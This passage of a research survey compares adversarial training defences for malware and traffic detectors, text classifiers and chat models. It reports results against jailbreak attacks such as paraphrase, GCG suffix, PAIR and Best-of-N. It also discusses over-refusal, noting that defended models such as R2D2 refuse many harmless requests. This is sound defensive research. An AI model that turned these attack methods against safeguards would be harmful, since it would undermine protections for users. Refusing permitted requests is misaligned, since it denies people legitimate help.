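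These scores appear to exclude texts that the model misclassified before the attack, so they would equal 100% minus the attack success rate. Converting them to accuracy under attack changes the advantages only slightly, to about 0.7, 5.4 and 2.7 points.

PWWS is also a weaker attack than TextFooler, so it leaves less room for improvement. A study of Android malware, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, corrects for this by dividing a defence's gain by the largest gain possible:

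$$R_{rel} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v} \times 100$$

Here $R_h$ is the defended model's score and $R_v$ is the undefended model's. This takes no extra training on the held-out attack, unlike rescaling by the best attainable accuracy. It changes the three advantages to −0.2, 6.4 and 1.9 points, so the difference in attack strength explains little of the Tweet Offensive result.

So most of the lead from training on TextFooler carried over to PWWS. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran both attacks with TextAttack's default settings, where TextFooler takes substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors and PWWS takes them from WordNet. The benefit therefore didn't depend on an identical word list or search method. But both attacks replace words with near-synonyms, so their lists must share some entries. Nobody measured that overlap, so the benefit could come from general robustness to word swaps, familiarity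 with particular swaps, or both.

DeepWordBug training uses typos and had no similar attack in the test, since both test attacks swap words. A typo-based test attack would probably have favoured the model trained on typos, so this experiment is better evidence about matching the type of edit than about validity. Even so, DeepWordBug training achieved between 12% and 56% of TextFooler training's gain, and its share was higher under PWWS than under TextFooler on every dataset. Extending DeepWordBug training from 5 to 20 epochs never brought it level with TextFooler training.

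### Traffic that could not exist

The traffic experiment comes closer to comparing augmentation with perturbation-based training. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained neural networks to detect three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut, from features such as the number of bytes sent through each port. They trained some networks on PGD perturbations of these features, which always broke the domain rules, and others on examples from FENCE, which always followed them. They then used FENCE to attack all the networks, trying to make botnet traffic look normal.

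| Botnet | Training | AUC without attack (%) | Robust accuracy under FENCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 97.54 | 0.00 |
| Neris | PGD | 97.30 | 100 |
| Neris | FENCE | 96.61 | 100 |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 63.52 | 84.85 |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.52 | 100 |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.64 | 100 |
| Virut | Ordinary | 79.96 | 70.84 |
| Virut | PGD | 78.75 | 100 |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.91 | 100 |

PGD training protected the networks as well as training on the test attack itself, and it reduced ordinary performance less on all three datasets. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, gains of 96% for PGD and 95.3% for FENCE, but these are also nearly equal.

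Both methods reached the maximum of 100%, so the experiment can't show which would have held up better against a stronger attack, or whether FENCE training gained any advantage from having seen the attack in training. An attack with a larger limit on its changes, or a second valid attack, could have revealed a difference.

Two of the datasets, Rbot and Virut, also provide little evidence about useful detectors. The Rbot detector had an AUC of only 63.52% before any attack, compared with 50% for random guessing, and FENCE training lowered it to 59.64%. Both detectors were fairly robust without any defence, which left at most 15 points to gain on Rbot and 29 on Virut. The Neris result is more informative because the detector was good and its robustness rose from 0% to 100%.

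As with the detectors of machine-written text, the robustness score covers only the class that attackers want to disguise, so a network could score higher just by labelling more traffic as botnet. AUC wouldn't show this, because it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. The share of normal traffic that each network flagged by mistake would show whether this happened.

Training on PGD's invalid examples protected the model here, but PGD also had more in common with the test attack, FENCE, than the validity check suggests. Both are gradient attacks. FENCE finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes it, and adjusts the related features to satisfy the domain rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave PGD the same distance limit of 12 that FENCE used, and both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through port 443.

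### Malware and the missing second attack

For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, on 24,222 features of Windows program files. They altered 1,500 malicious files with each attack, added the results to the training data and retrained the forest. They tested only against AIMED, an attack that evolves altered files with a genetic algorithm.

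| Examples added | Robust accuracy under AIMED (%) | Change (points) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.25 | – | 90.60 |
| AIMED | 95.24 | +18.99 | 91.20 |
| PGD | 76.83 | +0.58 | 90.60 |
| MoEvA2 | 75.75 | −0.50 | 90.60 |
| U-MoEvA2 | 75.35 | −0.90 | 90.71 |

Training on AIMED gained 19 points, while the best invalid attack gained 0.58, or about six of the 1,069 malicious test files, which is well within chance. Raising the number of invalid examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that examples that don't help at a small scale never will, whatever the budget. A fourfold increase is too small to support that conclusion, since PGD could have produced more than 20,000 times as many examples as AIMED in the same computing time. However, nothing in the flat results suggests that more examples would have helped.

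The effect of validity can't be separated from the effect of knowing the test attack here, because AIMED's examples were both the only valid ones and the only ones from the test attack. AIMED also changed the same 266 features in every file. A forest could learn to treat that pattern of changes as a sign of malware, which would work against AIMED and perhaps against nothing else. Adding a second valid attack to the test, or training on a valid attack other than AIMED, would have shown how much of the 19 points depended on training with the test attack.

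Training with MoEvA2 partly controls for information about the test attack, AIMED, because Dyrmishi and colleagues derived some of MoEvA2's rules from files that AIMED had altered. The training still didn't help, which suggests that information about the attack's constraints was of little use without examples of the changes themselves.

The PGD result is also weak because a random forest has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD on a separate neural network with a similar AUC and gave the resulting examples to the forest. Many of these may not have fooled the forest. Perturbation-based training normally generates examples against the current model at every step, whereas this was offline augmentation with examples generated against another model. The substitute network can't be the reason the MoEvA2 examples failed, since MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients, but the experiment is still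 a poor test of perturbation-based training.

### Direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference between domains by how closely the invalid changes resemble the valid ones. They measure direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes to the same input point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They measure size with a ratio they call aggressiveness:

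$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is distance, $\hat{x}$ is the altered version of $x$, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest real example that the model correctly assigns to the class the attacker wants. A value of 1 means the altered input is as far from $x$ as that example is.

| Data | Invalid attack | Similarity in direction | Size, invalid | Size, valid | Protection from invalid examples |
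|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Tweet Offensive | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

The malware row fits the explanation well. PGD moved files in a different direction from AIMED and only a tiny fraction as far. However, a few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average. The paper reports a mean size of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, which is impossible for about 1,500 non-negative values, and a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED. The two standard deviations are probably swapped.

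The measures don't explain why text did worse than traffic. The directions are about equally similar in both domains, and the sizes match better in text. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured direction at the model's last hidden layer. Any two attacks that succeed against a two-class model have to push the text across the same boundary there, so a high similarity is almost guaranteed. The traffic and malware figures come from the input features, so they aren't directly comparable with the text figures.

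Dyrmishi and colleagues also attribute the gap in text to TextFooler's examples covering more of the space than DeepWordBug's. On positive film reviews, TextFooler's dispersion score was 72% higher. But they define dispersion as the sum of distances from the centre, so an attack with more successful examples gets a higher score even if its examples are no more spread out. The average distance would have been a better measure.

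This explanation is plausible and agrees with the evidence from images that training helps most when it resembles the test. It also implies that validity matters mainly because valid examples tend to resemble valid attacks. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and the three domains they compared also differ in model, training procedure and attack type. A direct test would vary the size and direction of the invalid perturbations within one domain and measure whether protection changed as the explanation predicts.

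### A different attack on the same data

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) later tested five kinds of neural network on the same malware data and on botnet traffic that appears to be the Neris data. Its test attack, CAA, tries a gradient method and then a genetic search, and succeeds only if the altered example obeys the domain rules. The networks had either ordinary or adversarial training, so the benchmark can't rank augmentation against perturbations, but it shows how much baseline robustness depends on the model and the attack.

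Three of the five traffic networks caught 94% to 95% of botnet traffic under attack without any defence. Adversarial training raised the rate for a fourth, VIME, from 40.8% to 94.0%. The fifth, TabNet, fell from 96.0% to 0% under attack when undefended. After adversarial training, it caught only 0.2% even without an attack. The 0% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for their undefended Neris detector is therefore specific to that network and to FENCE.

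On the malware data, every undefended network stayed between 93% and 97% under CAA, while the random forest had dropped to 76% under AIMED. These results differ in both model and attack. CAA could change the features only within a small distance, whereas AIMED made far larger changes. A benchmark that used only CAA could not have shown a benefit from any training method.

Simonetto and colleagues also compared attacks that ignore the domain rules with attacks that obey them. After ordinary training, a network's robustness to rule-breaking attacks didn't predict its robustness to valid ones. After adversarial training combined with synthetic training data, the two were linearly related for three of the five network types. Invalid examples may therefore be more useful for training than for testing.

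### Android malware under a held-out valid attack

Bostani and colleagues used two valid attacks, whereas the Windows experiment had only one. PK-Greedy takes code containing the features the classifier relies on most from harmless Android apps and implants it in a malicious app. EvadeDroid also alters real apps. Bostani and colleagues trained classifiers with each of these attacks and with two gradient methods, PGD and JSMA, which change features without checking whether an app could have them. Adversarial examples made up the same share of training in each case. Within each comparison, every attack had the same limit on the number of changed features, but the limit differed between the PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid comparisons.

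These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, of neural networks that used DREBIN, a long list of mostly absent app features:

| Limit on changed features | Training | Under PK-Greedy | Under EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | PGD | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| 50 | JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| 50 | PK-Greedy | 63.6 (seen) | 0.3 |
| 80 | PGD | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| 80 | JSMA | 36.3 | 50.9 |
| 80 | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 (seen) |

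Training on PK-Greedy examples beat training on PGD examples by 31.0 points when the test attack was PK-Greedy, but lost by 27.3 points when it was EvadeDroid, a seen-attack advantage of 58.3 points. Compared with training on JSMA examples, the advantage was 52.4 points. A benchmark that tested only with PK-Greedy would have ranked the valid examples first, as the Windows experiment did with AIMED. However, the valid PK-Greedy examples gave almost no protection against EvadeDroid, which is also a valid attack, while the invalid PGD and JSMA examples protected against both test attacks.

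Training on valid examples doesn't guarantee the best result even against the attack that produced them. The network trained on EvadeDroid scored lower under EvadeDroid than either network trained on invalid perturbations. A linear classifier scored 46.1% under PK-Greedy after PGD training, but only 9.7% after training on PK-Greedy itself. However, PGD training cut the linear classifier's F1 score on unaltered apps from 86.1 to 72.6, while PK-Greedy training cut it only to 85.1. Neither method noticeably lowered the neural networks' F1 scores on unaltered apps.

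These results depend heavily on how the classifier represents an app. A linear classifier trained on EvadeDroid scored 31.7% under PK-Greedy with RAMDA, a shorter and denser set of features, compared with 0.5% on DREBIN. Bostani and colleagues suggest that training covers more of the weak regions when there are fewer dimensions. With fewer features, two valid attacks may also be more likely to change the same ones. A large seen-attack advantage on one representation may therefore not appear on another.

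### The same changes with a new search

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest result in favour of valid examples. It studies a model from a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox. Its method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to alter these reports. At each step the agent chooses the kind of change, the section of the report and the new text. It can add entries or replace most kinds of existing ones, such as file names, but it can't remove any, since removing an action might break the malware.

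The agent attacks the model, the model trains on the altered reports with their correct labels, and the cycle repeats 15 times. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues recognised that testing on reports from the same agent would overstate robustness, so they trained a new agent from scratch for the final test. These are the attack success rates:

| Task | Limit on changes | No defence | Gradient-based training | AutoRobust |
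|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | 1,000 | 73.8% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Malware or harmless | 2,000 | 80.2% | 71.8% | 1.6% |
| Which malware family | 1,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Which malware family | 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these limits allow very large changes. Clean accuracy stayed at about 99% throughout. The result with the new agent can't be explained by the model memorising one agent's behaviour, but the new agent chose from the same set of changes as the agents used in training. AutoRobust training used information about the attack space that gradient-based training lacked.

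Tsingenopoulos and colleagues accept this, and argue that developers should train on every change an attacker could really make and no others. They also prove that a model resists a share $p$ of attacks from a given set of changes exactly when the best possible agent succeeds on a share $1-p$. Reinforcement learning may not find that agent, so a measured success rate of 0% is strong evidence of resistance but not a guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who find a change outside the set, and the Android results show how much such changes can matter.

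### Random changes and broken programs

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues separate the effect of knowing what kinds of changes an attack can make from the effect of searching for changes that mislead the model. They trained MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs, on programs altered by attacks that keep them working. Disp moves instructions elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with code that does nothing, Kreuk appends bytes chosen to mislead the model, and IPR rewrites instructions in place. For each attack, they also made an unguided version that applied the same kinds of changes at random.

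| Attack, in training and test | No defence | Trained on random changes | Trained on the guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | 90% | 78% | 13% |
| Kreuk | 84% | 79% | 30% |

Random changes achieved only 16% of the guided attack's gain for Disp and 9% for Kreuk. For IPR they achieved no gain, and the attack success rate stayed at 26%. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments with text, by contrast, a dozen random samples per text achieved at least half of the best method's gain. A file has far more possible changes than a review, so random sampling is less likely to find the harmful ones. Knowing the attack space may therefore help a malware defender much less if they can't also search it well.

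Lucas and colleagues set each model's alarm threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless programs, so a model couldn't look robust by flagging everything. At that false-alarm rate, training on Kreuk with larger file-size increases cut the share of malware caught from 96% to 17%, and the attack then succeeded more often than before.

Training also gave models some protection against attacks they hadn't trained on. Training on one pass of Disp cut IPR's success rate by about a quarter but Kreuk's by only 6%, relative to the undefended model. With ten passes, both rates fell by at least another 20%. Lucas and colleagues attribute the benefit against IPR to the similar ways Disp and IPR change code, and the benefit against Kreuk to the inserted bytes, which extra passes make more misleading.

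Lucas and colleagues then tested that idea with invalid examples. Their Greedy perturbation finds the bytes that most influence the classification and sets them to misleading values, whether or not the program still runs. Training on these broken programs gave some protection against all three valid attacks. Unlike the PGD examples that failed to help the random forest, the Greedy examples were made to target the model being trained. A model trained on three attacks together came close to the best robustness they had achieved against each attack separately.

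## Language models trained on jailbreak prompts or on embedding perturbations

Chat models allow a more direct comparison than malware detectors because researchers have trained separate copies of the same model on attack prompts, which are meant to elicit harmful answers, and on embedding perturbations, then tested each copy against the same attacks. Paraphrase attacks reword the request, and suffix attacks append a string of characters chosen by an optimiser. In the main experiment, a model trained on paraphrases resisted paraphrases but not suffixes, a model trained on suffixes did the reverse, and a model trained on embedding perturbations showed intermediate resistance to both.

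### Training a model to refuse

A chat model has no fixed set of labels, so a wrong answer must be defined differently than for a classifier. The correct response to a harmful request is a refusal, and rewording the request doesn't change that. An attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer, and another language model usually judges whether it did. Unlike most tests of classifiers, these tests also count requests that the model would have answered without an attack. Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023 that is small and weak by present standards, complied with 85% of harmful requests without an attack, and a suffix attack also succeeded 85% of the time, so the attack added little.

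*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for chat models, introduced the loss that most of these methods share. Let $\hat{x}$ be the attacked version of a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer, $r$ a refusal, and $(u, v)$ an ordinary request with a good answer. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(h \mid \hat{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(r \mid \hat{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(v \mid u)\right]$$

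Training lowers $L$. The "away" term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and the "toward" term falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The last term keeps the model useful for ordinary requests. For example, if a model gives the harmful answer with probability 50% and the refusal with probability 10%, the first two terms add up to 1.6. If training changes the probabilities to 1% and 90%, the sum drops to −4.5. The away term has no lower limit because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so training can keep reducing it long after the probability of the harmful answer has become negligible. Some developers therefore cut a term off once it passes a threshold.

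The two families of defence differ in where $\hat{x}$ comes from. R2D2, the defence introduced with HarmBench, is online augmentation. It runs a suffix attack called GCG throughout training. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, proposed continuous adversarial training (CAT), which leaves the words of the request alone and perturbs their embeddings $E(x)$:

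$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \log P_\theta(h \mid E(x) + \delta)$$

This resembles the inner problem in FreeLB, except that the perturbation targets one particular harmful answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a variant that perturbs the network's internal activations instead.

### Opposite rankings under paraphrases and suffixes

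*MIXAT* (2025) compares both families on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. Its PAP-AT model trains only on paraphrases from PAP, an attack that rewords requests persuasively. MixAT, the paper's proposed method, trains on both paraphrases and embedding perturbations. The table gives percentage attack success rates on Zephyr-7B. Like PAP, the TAP and PAIR attacks reword the request, while AutoDAN searches for readable jailbreak text.

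| Training | Plain request | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | GCG | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 0.0 (seen) | 77.5 |
| PAP-AT | 17.5 | 2.5 (seen) | 5.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| CAT, retrained | 0.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
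| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 (seen) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Lower success rates are better, so PAP-AT's lead over CAT is CAT's rate minus its own. With PAP as the seen attack and GCG as the held-out one, the seen-attack advantage is

$$[25.0 - 2.5] - [12.5 - 55.0] = 22.5 - (-42.5) = 65 \text{ points}$$

R2D2 leads CAT by 12.5 points under GCG but trails it by 40 under PAP, a difference of 52.5 points between the two attacks. A benchmark that used only GCG would rank R2D2 first, CAT second and PAP-AT last, and one that used only PAP would reverse the order.

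PAP-AT's advantage over CAT depends heavily on the held-out attack. It is 65 points with GCG, zero with TAP, −17.5 with PAIR, and 80 with human-written jailbreaks. PAP-AT still resists TAP and PAIR much better than CAT does, presumably because PAP, TAP and PAIR all reword the request, so training on one prepares a model for the others.

PAP-AT also differs slightly from ordinary augmentation because its adversarial training data contained paraphrases but no plain harmful requests. Their absence probably explains why 17.5% of plain requests succeeded, and may have contributed to PAP-AT's weakness against suffixes, which leave the original request intact.

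The paper repeats the comparison on five other models. These are PAP-AT's leads over retrained CAT, in points:

| Model | Lead under PAP | Lead under GCG | Seen-attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | +22.5 | −42.5 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | +50.0 | −12.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama3-8B | +27.5 | −45.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +32.5 | −35.0 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +20.0 | −62.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −7.5 | −67.5 | 60.0 |

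The ranking reverses on five of the six. On the largest model, PAP-AT cut PAP's success rate only from 60% to 35%, and AutoDAN's rose from 17.5% to 55%. PAP-AT did worse than CAT there even against PAP, the attack it was trained on, yet the advantage was about as large as elsewhere.

### How much forty prompts can show

With 40 requests, each success or failure changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for Zephyr-7B using Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when rates are near zero.

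| Training | PAP | Interval | GCG | Interval | At least one | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 50–78 | 0.0 | 0–9 | 77.5 | 62–88 |
| PAP-AT | 2.5 | 0–13 | 55.0 | 40–69 | 77.5 | 62–88 |
| CAT, retrained | 25.0 | 14–40 | 12.5 | 5–26 | 67.5 | 52–80 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0–9 | 12.5 | 5–26 | 15.0 | 7–29 |

The reversal between PAP-AT and CAT remains after accounting for uncertainty. PAP-AT's lead under PAP has an interval of 8 to 38 points, and CAT's lead under GCG has an interval of 22 to 58 points. The seen-attack advantage of 65 points has an interval of roughly 40 to 87. These calculations treat the models' results as independent, although every model was tested on the same requests. Results for each request would allow a more precise paired comparison.

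The smaller differences may be due to chance. R2D2 leads CAT by five requests under GCG, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. In the "at least one" column, CAT's 10-point lead over the two prompt-trained models is four requests and could easily be chance. MixAT's 52.5-point lead over CAT in that column is far too large to be explained by chance.

The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. The attacks are also random, and *MIXAT* includes three runs of each attack against the released CAT model, which differs from the retrained one. On the same 40 requests, PAIR succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time, and the "at least one" score was 70%, 40% and 55%. A single run of PAIR is therefore weak evidence about CAT. GCG's success rate varied much less, at 5.0%, 7.5% and 5.0%.

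Results also vary between laboratories. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retested released models on 40 HarmBench requests. GCG succeeded against the released Zephyr CAT model 15% of the time, two to three times the rate reported in *MIXAT*. It succeeded 22.5% of the time against their own retrained CAT model and never against the released MixAT model. In *MIXAT*, GCG had succeeded equally often against retrained CAT and MixAT, so the evidence doesn't settle which resists suffixes better. PAP-AT's 55% is well above all of these figures.

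In a larger test of 240 requests, the released CAT model scored 38.3% under PAP, with an interval of only about 6 points either way. This is close to the 40.0% from 40 requests. The larger test did not include PAP-AT. It also left out GCG, the attack that reverses the ranking, which takes the most computing and would have needed six days per model.

### Counting a request as broken if any attack works

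The "at least one" score treats a request as broken if any attack in the test suite succeeds on it. If $s_{i,a}$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a s_{i,a}$$

The score approximates the success rate of an attacker who tries every attack. It is at least as high as the success rate of the best single attack, and adding attacks can raise it but not lower it, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same list of attacks.

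The list probably explains why *MIXAT* gives MixAT's score as 15% in its main table and 12.5% in the text. In another table, the same model scores 12.5% without human-written jailbreaks. With those jailbreaks added, the attacks would succeed on one more request out of 40.

R2D2 and PAP-AT both score 77.5% but fail under different attacks. A developer can also improve the score easily by training on one of the listed attacks. Adding GCG examples to a tenth of MixAT's training mix lowered GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5% and the "at least one" score from 15% to 7.5%. The model became safer against the listed attacks, but this doesn't show that it would resist a new one.

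Whether the score should include attacks seen in training therefore depends on its purpose. A score used to decide whether to deploy a model should include every attack on the list, because real attackers may use all of them. But a comparison of training methods should exclude, for every model, any attack that any of the developers trained on. Excluding only each model's own training attack would also be unfair, because a shorter list lowers the score.

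Based on the published rates, the score without PAP and GCG would lie between 45% and 77.5% for R2D2, between 57.5% and 77.5% for PAP-AT, and between 55% and 67.5% for CAT. Each lower limit is the success rate of the best remaining attack, and each upper limit is the score with all attacks included. These ranges overlap too much to rank the three.

### Training length, cost and refusals

The models in the main table did not train for equally long. These are the paper's estimates for Zephyr-7B, with the share of harmless requests that each model answered in XSTest, a set of 250 questions designed to expose excessive refusal:

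| Training | Steps | Estimated cost | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 2,000 | $192 | 33.6% |
| CAT, retrained | 760 | $20 | 50.0% |
| PAP-AT | 300 | $9 | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 300 | $11 | 74.0% |

Unequal training length doesn't explain the reversal. The paper also reports results for CAT trained on the shorter schedule that PAP-AT used. Against this version, PAP succeeded 47.5% of the time and GCG 12.5%. PAP-AT's seen-attack advantage over it is 87.5 points, larger than before, and the two models' "at least one" scores differ by one request.

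In the text-classification experiments, augmentation took many times as long as perturbation-based training. Here the two methods cost about the same per step, because another language model writes the paraphrases for less than a dollar per run. Suffixes are still expensive, and adding them to a tenth of MixAT's training mix raised the training cost from about $11 to $80.

Refusals complicate the comparison more than cost does, because every attack would fail against a model that refused everything. R2D2 answered only 30% of a separate set of 40 simple harmless questions phrased like HarmBench requests, while the other models in the table answered at least 95%. Attacks on R2D2 may have low success rates partly because it refuses anything that looks like a HarmBench request.

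A test on 40 harmful requests from XSTest supports this suspicion. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of the HarmBench requests but 87.5% of the XSTest requests, almost as often as against the undefended model. TAP's success rate against R2D2 rose from 15% to 62.5%. Familiarity with a benchmark's requests can look like robustness, as it did with the classifiers that recognised a dataset instead of an attack. CAT and PAP-AT did not get worse on the new requests, although their training requests also resembled HarmBench's.

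CAT's refusals may likewise account for some of its lead over PAP-AT under suffix attacks. A fairer comparison would adjust both models until they answered the same share of harmless requests. But this share varies a lot between training runs. Three MixAT models that differed only in their random seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest's harmless questions.

### Perturbing the paraphrases

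MixAT tests whether a model can have the strengths of both families. It starts from a paraphrase as often as from a plain request and perturbs the embeddings of whichever it has chosen. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a request, the perturbed paraphrases come from

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{x' + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon\}$$

One setting in the paper's sweep isolates the effect of the perturbations better than the main table does. When every training example starts from a paraphrase, the only difference from PAP-AT is the perturbation on top:

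| Trained only on paraphrases | PAP | GCG | Human-written | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without perturbations (PAP-AT) | 2.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0% |
| With perturbations | 0.0 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 93.6% |

Perturbing the embeddings cut GCG's success rate by 52.5 percentage points without training on any suffixes or increasing refusals. The drop is much too large to be due to chance, even with 40 requests. It is the paper's strongest evidence that embedding perturbations protect against attacks the developer hasn't run.

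Perturbing the paraphrases also worked better than alternating between paraphrases and perturbed plain requests. The paper tried nine proportions of paraphrases in each method, and perturbed paraphrases gave a lower "at least one" score at eight of them.

MixAT's lead over CAT on Zephyr-7B comes entirely from PAP, TAP and PAIR, the attacks that reword requests. GCG succeeds equally often against both models, and MixAT does slightly worse against human-written jailbreaks. MixAT also showed no advantage under two attacks reported outside the main table. BEAST, a token-level attack, never succeeded against either model on Zephyr-7B, and an attack that fills the prompt with examples succeeded 8% of the time against MixAT and never against CAT on Llama3-8B. MixAT's lead would have been much smaller in a test suite with fewer paraphrase attacks. On Llama3.1-8B, however, MixAT also beat CAT under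 GCG, by 15 points.

The paper also tried a static variant, which generates its adversarial examples offline. This raised the "at least one" score from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama3-8B. Chance could explain the rise on Zephyr-7B but not on Llama3-8B. Ivgi and Berant found the same advantage for online augmentation in text classifiers.

### Newer comparisons on held-out attacks

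The closest new comparison is by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given answer, to write training prompts for harmful answers. One model trained on these prompts alone, and another, DAT, trained on them with embedding perturbations on top. The test suite included Inpainting, an attack that writes its prompts by the same method, and Best-of-N, which tries many random variants of a request. These are success rates in per cent on 100 harmful requests, for Llama3-8B:

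| Training | Inpainting | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 100 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 23 (seen) | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 88 |
| CAT | 88 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 77 | 4 (seen) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 |
| DAT | 32 (seen) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 36 |

Augmentation with diffusion prompts beat CAT by 65 points under Inpainting and lost by 16 under GCG, so the seen-attack advantage is 81 points. With Best-of-N as the held-out attack, the advantage is 153 points. It can exceed 100 because it is the difference between a 65-point lead under Inpainting and an 88-point deficit under Best-of-N. Both models score 88% on "at least one" because each has one attack that nearly always works against it.

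DAT adds perturbations to augmentation. Compared with training on the same kind of prompts alone, it cut Best-of-N's success rate from 88% to zero and GCG's from 20% to 8%, but Inpainting's rose from 23% to 32%.

Hu and colleagues present DAT's "at least one" score of 36% as a large improvement over 77% to 94% for other defences. Most of that gap comes from Inpainting, the attack that DAT's training imitates. Without Inpainting, the score on Llama3-8B would lie between 8% and 18% for DAT, between 13% and 17% for CAT, and between 4% and 10% for MixAT. DAT would then have no clear lead over CAT and would probably trail MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT would still lead CAT without Inpainting, with a score of at most 8% against at least 14%, so training on diffusion prompts helped there against attacks that it didn't imitate.

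Hu and colleagues tuned their settings on CAT and then used them for DAT, which should favour CAT if anything. Using 16 diffusion prompts per request instead of one cut Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. They attribute the drop to better coverage of natural language, but they measured it only under Inpainting, so it could equally be due to better coverage of that attack.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) tested continuous adversarial training (CAT) on six models against six attacks not used in training. CAT lowered the attack success rate in 35 of the 36 model-attack pairs. On Mistral-7B, for example, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4% and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%. However, the share of Mistral-7B's answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model also fell, from 91%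 to 16%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that share fell only from 91% to 77%, but GCG still succeeded 20.6% of the time after training.

Fu and Wang also offer a partial explanation of why perturbing embeddings should help against altered text at all. They analyse a simplified linear model that learns a regression task from $N$ examples in its prompt, of which an attacker may alter $M$ by up to $\rho$ each. Its error under attack is at most of the order

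$$\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}$$

plus a constant, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix (how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions) and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit in training. For a given matrix, a larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound, and the defender needs no knowledge of how the attacker searches. A lower bound on the error isn't involved, so the formula permits better robustness without guaranteeing it, and a linear regression model is a long way from a chat model.

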